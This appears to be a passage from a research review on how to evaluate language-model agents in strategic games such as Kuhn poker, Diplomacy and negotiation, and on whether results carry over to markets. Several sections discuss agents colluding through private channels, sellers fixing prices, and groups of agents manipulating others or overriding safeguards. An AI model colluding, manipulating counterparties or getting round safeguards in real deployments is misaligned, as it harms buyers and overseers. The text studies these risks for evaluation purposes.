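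A better test would also let players exchange messages before their first choice. Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced attacks by helping players to signal and build trust. However, players could not read each other's messages until the next period, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first period. Almost all of the difference from the basic version had therefore appeared before anyone read a message. Knowing that messages were possible may have made the models more peaceful, but the content of the messages can explain very little of the effect.

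#### Open-ended actions and uncertain rules

Simulated organisations, such as the hospital in *Colosseum* or a vending business, would show what happens when agents must think of their options as well as choose between them. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models a menu of legal moves, and even the worst model needed a random replacement for only 0.33% of its moves. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tested different models, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. Orders in Diplomacy are still far more limited than decisions in a company.

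Shadarevian and colleagues accidentally tested a mild form of uncertain rules. Of their 50 rulebooks, 34 left out a detail or misstated when players paid a cost. When the researchers corrected the rulebooks and replayed some matches, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Negotiators face a harder problem when they do not know what the other side wants. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests this with simulated buyers and sellers who differ in urgency, limits and behaviour. In every round, the model sends a message, makes an offer and estimates the other side's hidden type. This lets researchers check whether the model's offers follow from its estimates, as models' actions failed to do in the enlarged Kuhn poker.

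#### Outsiders and real consequences

Customers, regulators and new competitors can all change their behaviour in response to AI agents, and so can the agents' own users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could each choose a model and tell it to act selfishly or for the group. Users tended to copy others whose agents had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish agents took over and everyone did badly. A test with a fixed set of players would not show this, because nobody could replace a cooperative agent with a more profitable one.

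Trials such as Anthropic's small shop can have real consequences, unlike simulations, so researchers should keep the sums small and the decisions reversible. A model might still recognise the trial as a test.

#### What researchers ask for

Researchers have suggested studying many of these properties. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games, larger groups, agent tasks and play over several deals to future work. Chupilkin proposes games with private information about strength or determination, coalitions that players form themselves, messages that lower the sender's payoff, lasting reputations, and institutions that can check or enforce promises.

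Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call for tests of whether agents can cooperate and whether groups of agents become better at manipulation, collusion or overriding safeguards. They also want open-ended simulations of how groups change over time. Their most relevant evaluation priority here is to study how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

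### What can replace an exact equilibrium?

Adding these properties usually makes an exact equilibrium impossible to calculate. Free conversation has no complete list of moves for a computer to search, and games with shared gains may have no single equilibrium to measure against.

Even a large game can have an equilibrium that is easy to calculate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, had 50 copies of GPT-5 predict how many of them would take part in an activity that became more valuable as more joined. Each agent makes only one yes-or-no choice, which keeps the calculation simple. The models expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. Most rich environments are not this simple, so researchers need other measures.

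#### Trained best responses

Researchers can train an opponent to beat a particular agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. However, a poorly trained opponent can make the agent look less exploitable than it is.

In Kuhn poker, exploitability measured with a partly trained opponent can be half the true value. A first player who always bets the king and never bluffs has an exploitability of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If training reduces the opponent's calls with the queen from one in three to one in six, rather than to zero, the measured figure is 1/36.

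Training an opponent can also require a huge number of games, which is expensive when a language model makes every move. Willis and colleagues' method could reduce the cost. They had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which can play without further calls to the model. However, the program may play differently from how the model would if it chose each move separately.

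#### A cooperative optimum

In games with shared gains, researchers can compare a group's total payoff with the best possible total, as *Colosseum* does. Willis and colleagues score the total on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible).

A low score does not always mean that agents were selfish. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, players avoid a disaster if at least half of them contribute. Each player receives 2 points if the disaster is avoided, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1 point either way. With four players, the best total is 10, when exactly two contribute. The worst is 3, when only one contributes, which is too few to avoid the disaster. If everybody contributes, the total is 8 and the score is (8 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 0.71. If nobody contributes, the total is 4 and the score is 0.14.

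The score can also change when behaviour does not. In a group of 256 where nobody contributes, the score is 0.25 instead of 0.14, because the worst possible outcome is relatively worse in the larger group. A researcher who compared only the scores might conclude that larger groups cooperate more.

Researchers must also decide whose payoffs to include. The best joint outcome for two sellers is the monopoly price, so a measure that left out the buyers would reward collusion. An approximate optimum may also fall short of the best possible result. In *TERMS-Bench*, a language model with full information sometimes beat the supposedly ideal player, which could choose only from a limited set of offers.

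#### Replacing one agent

A third approach is to replay the same situation with one agent replaced by a standard one, then measure how everyone's results change. Diplomacy studies use a related method. *DipLLM* (2025), which tests a language model trained to play the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, gives one power to one agent and the other six to copies of an opponent. If the agent is as strong as the opponent, it should win one game in seven.

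A model's score depends on the other players. In one of Shadarevian and colleagues' three-card games, equilibrium play includes bluffing with the jack. GPT-6 Astra bluffed, but Llama 3.3 called every time and won six chips from each bluff. Astra scored below average in that game despite having the highest overall score. The same bluffs would have done better against a player that sometimes folded. The choice of seat matters too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* always had the tested model play France, so its results may not hold for a power with different neighbours.

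Replacing agents one at a time can also assign too much or too little responsibility. Suppose two partners take 10 points from an outsider, and the scheme fails if either partner leaves. Replacing each in turn attributes 10 points of harm to each partner, for a total of 20. If either partner could carry out the scheme alone, replacing one would change nothing, and both would appear harmless. Researchers therefore need to replace pairs of agents as well as individuals.

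### A study that could settle the question

A direct study would start with two-player Kuhn poker, using four cards instead of three so that the same deck would work with a third player. Researchers would then create versions that each add one property.

| Property | Change to the game |
|---|---|
| More players | A third player joins |
| Shared gains | The bank pays each player half a chip when both check |
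| Repeated meetings | Players see each other's names and all their earlier hands |
| Free conversation | Players exchange messages before betting |
| Open-ended actions | Players can write any agreement about dividing their chips, and a referee enforces it |
| Uncertain rules | The deck has four or five cards, and players do not know which |
| Responsive outsider | As with shared gains, but the bank pays less if players check often |
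| Real consequences | The chips determine how two charities divide a real donation |

Each model would keep the same version, settings and memory throughout. Computers could still solve some of these games exactly, including those with shared gains or an uncertain deck, so the researchers could try out trained opponents, cooperative scores and replacement on games with known answers before using them elsewhere.

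#### Predictions and held-out environments

The researchers would test the models on the basic game, then publish their predictions for every other version. A second team would then choose several markets, negotiations and simulated organisations, and both forms of Diplomacy. The first team would predict the results for these too, without having used them to adjust its methods. Shadarevian and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they fixed their predictions for ten new betting games before any model had played them.

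A single negotiation game would not be enough to test whether the findings generalise. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that the model Mistral-Small did well in two negotiation games but poorly in a third.

The study would need three separate tests:

- **Size.** The researchers predict a number for each model, such as its bluffing rate as a share of the correct rate or its earnings in a market. They then plot results against predictions. If the sizes carry over, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. In Shadarevian and colleagues' ten new games the slope was 0.81, with an uncertainty range of 0.38 to 1.21.
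- **Rank order.** The researchers compare the models' order in Kuhn poker with their order in each new environment, both overall and among models of similar general ability. Without the second comparison, the result might show only that strong models beat weak ones everywhere.
- **Mechanism.** The researchers apply the same remedy in every environment. For example, they tell the model what its opponent probably holds or wants. If poor inference caused the losses in both poker and negotiation, the information should help in both. If models infer correctly but fail to use what they know, it should help little, and asking them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own may work better. A control group would receive equally long but useless information.

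For collusion, the equivalent remedy is to close the private channel and see whether the partners lose their advantage. The researchers should also say in advance what would count as failure, such as a remedy that works only in Kuhn poker.

#### Checking the measurements

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit of their own earlier study shows why the raw responses need checking. In one of their games, players receive a number from 1 to 6, claim to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge each other's claims. The study's first version reported that models' bluffing approached an equilibrium rate of 34%, but the researchers had calculated that rate using different payoffs from those in the game. The correct equilibrium rate for players with low numbers, the group they had measured, was two-thirds.

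The apparent approach to 34% was also largely due to a software error. A limit on response length left some models no room to answer after their reasoning, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with a fixed move that was never a bluff. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns.

GPT-4o-mini's bluffing also depended on how the game was worded. It bluffed with 8% of its low numbers when given the original description, but with 65% and 67% when given two plainer ones. Claude Haiku stayed close to 59% with all three. A study of generalisation should therefore use several wordings in every environment, or researchers may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the added property.

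### How many models are enough?

A study of this kind could measure each model precisely and still include too few models. To estimate a bluffing rate to within 5 percentage points, researchers need at most about 385 decisions with the lowest card. In the four-card game, a player receives that card in one hand out of four on average, so 385 decisions take about 1,540 hands in one seat. Testing twenty models on the basic game and eight variations would take roughly 277,000 hands.

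More hands make each model's score more accurate, but the test of rank order depends on the number of models. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With eight models, this becomes 1 − Σd²/84. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.74 in either direction would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. The squared differences can therefore add up to no more than 22 for a positive result to be significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, a study with eight models would miss it more often than not.

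| Number of models | Smallest correlation significant at 5% | Approximate 95% range if the observed correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.61 to 0.90 |

A statistically significant result shows only that the correlation is probably not zero. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to nearly perfect. The correlation of 0.54 between betting skill and the total value of negotiated deals came from ten models, so it could be due to chance.

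Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported a correlation of −0.95 across seven models between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. They had to withdraw that figure after they removed invalid responses, which left only four models with usable results for both skills. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal between the two rankings would have a p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%, which is above the 5% threshold for significance.

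Adding several versions of the same model only partly solves the problem, because they may behave similarly. Twenty such versions could provide much less information than twenty models with different training. A study should therefore include models from many developers and check whether the result holds when each model family is left out in turn.

### Records from deployed agents

Field data would show how often agents have an opportunity to deceive or collude, which an experiment cannot show because the researchers create the opportunity. It would also reveal harms that poker scores do not measure. For example, Willis and colleagues cite AI web crawlers that competed to download training data and overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites, damage that required neither bluffing nor collusion.

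The necessary records are spread across several organisations. AI developers may have logs of what their models wrote and which tools they used. The companies that deploy the models know what instructions they gave them, as well as their own costs and profits. Online marketplaces can see offers and sales from both sides, and poker sites have records of complete hands. A marketplace that saw two sellers raise their prices together would need the other records to tell collusion from a rise in costs. Regulators and courts can sometimes require companies to hand over such records, while independent researchers usually depend on the companies' cooperation.

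Even complete records could be misleading. If companies deploy only the agents that do well in tests, the weak ones never produce field data. The remaining agents have similar test scores, so the correlation between tests and field results will look low even if the tests identify weak agents well. Companies also update models and instructions, so the agent now setting prices may differ from the one tested last month.

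A marketplace could avoid much of this by running the poker tests on each agent before it starts trading and again after every update. It would admit agents regardless of their scores, with low spending limits, and give an independent team the scores, messages and sales. The team could then compare how the same agents behave in poker and in trading.
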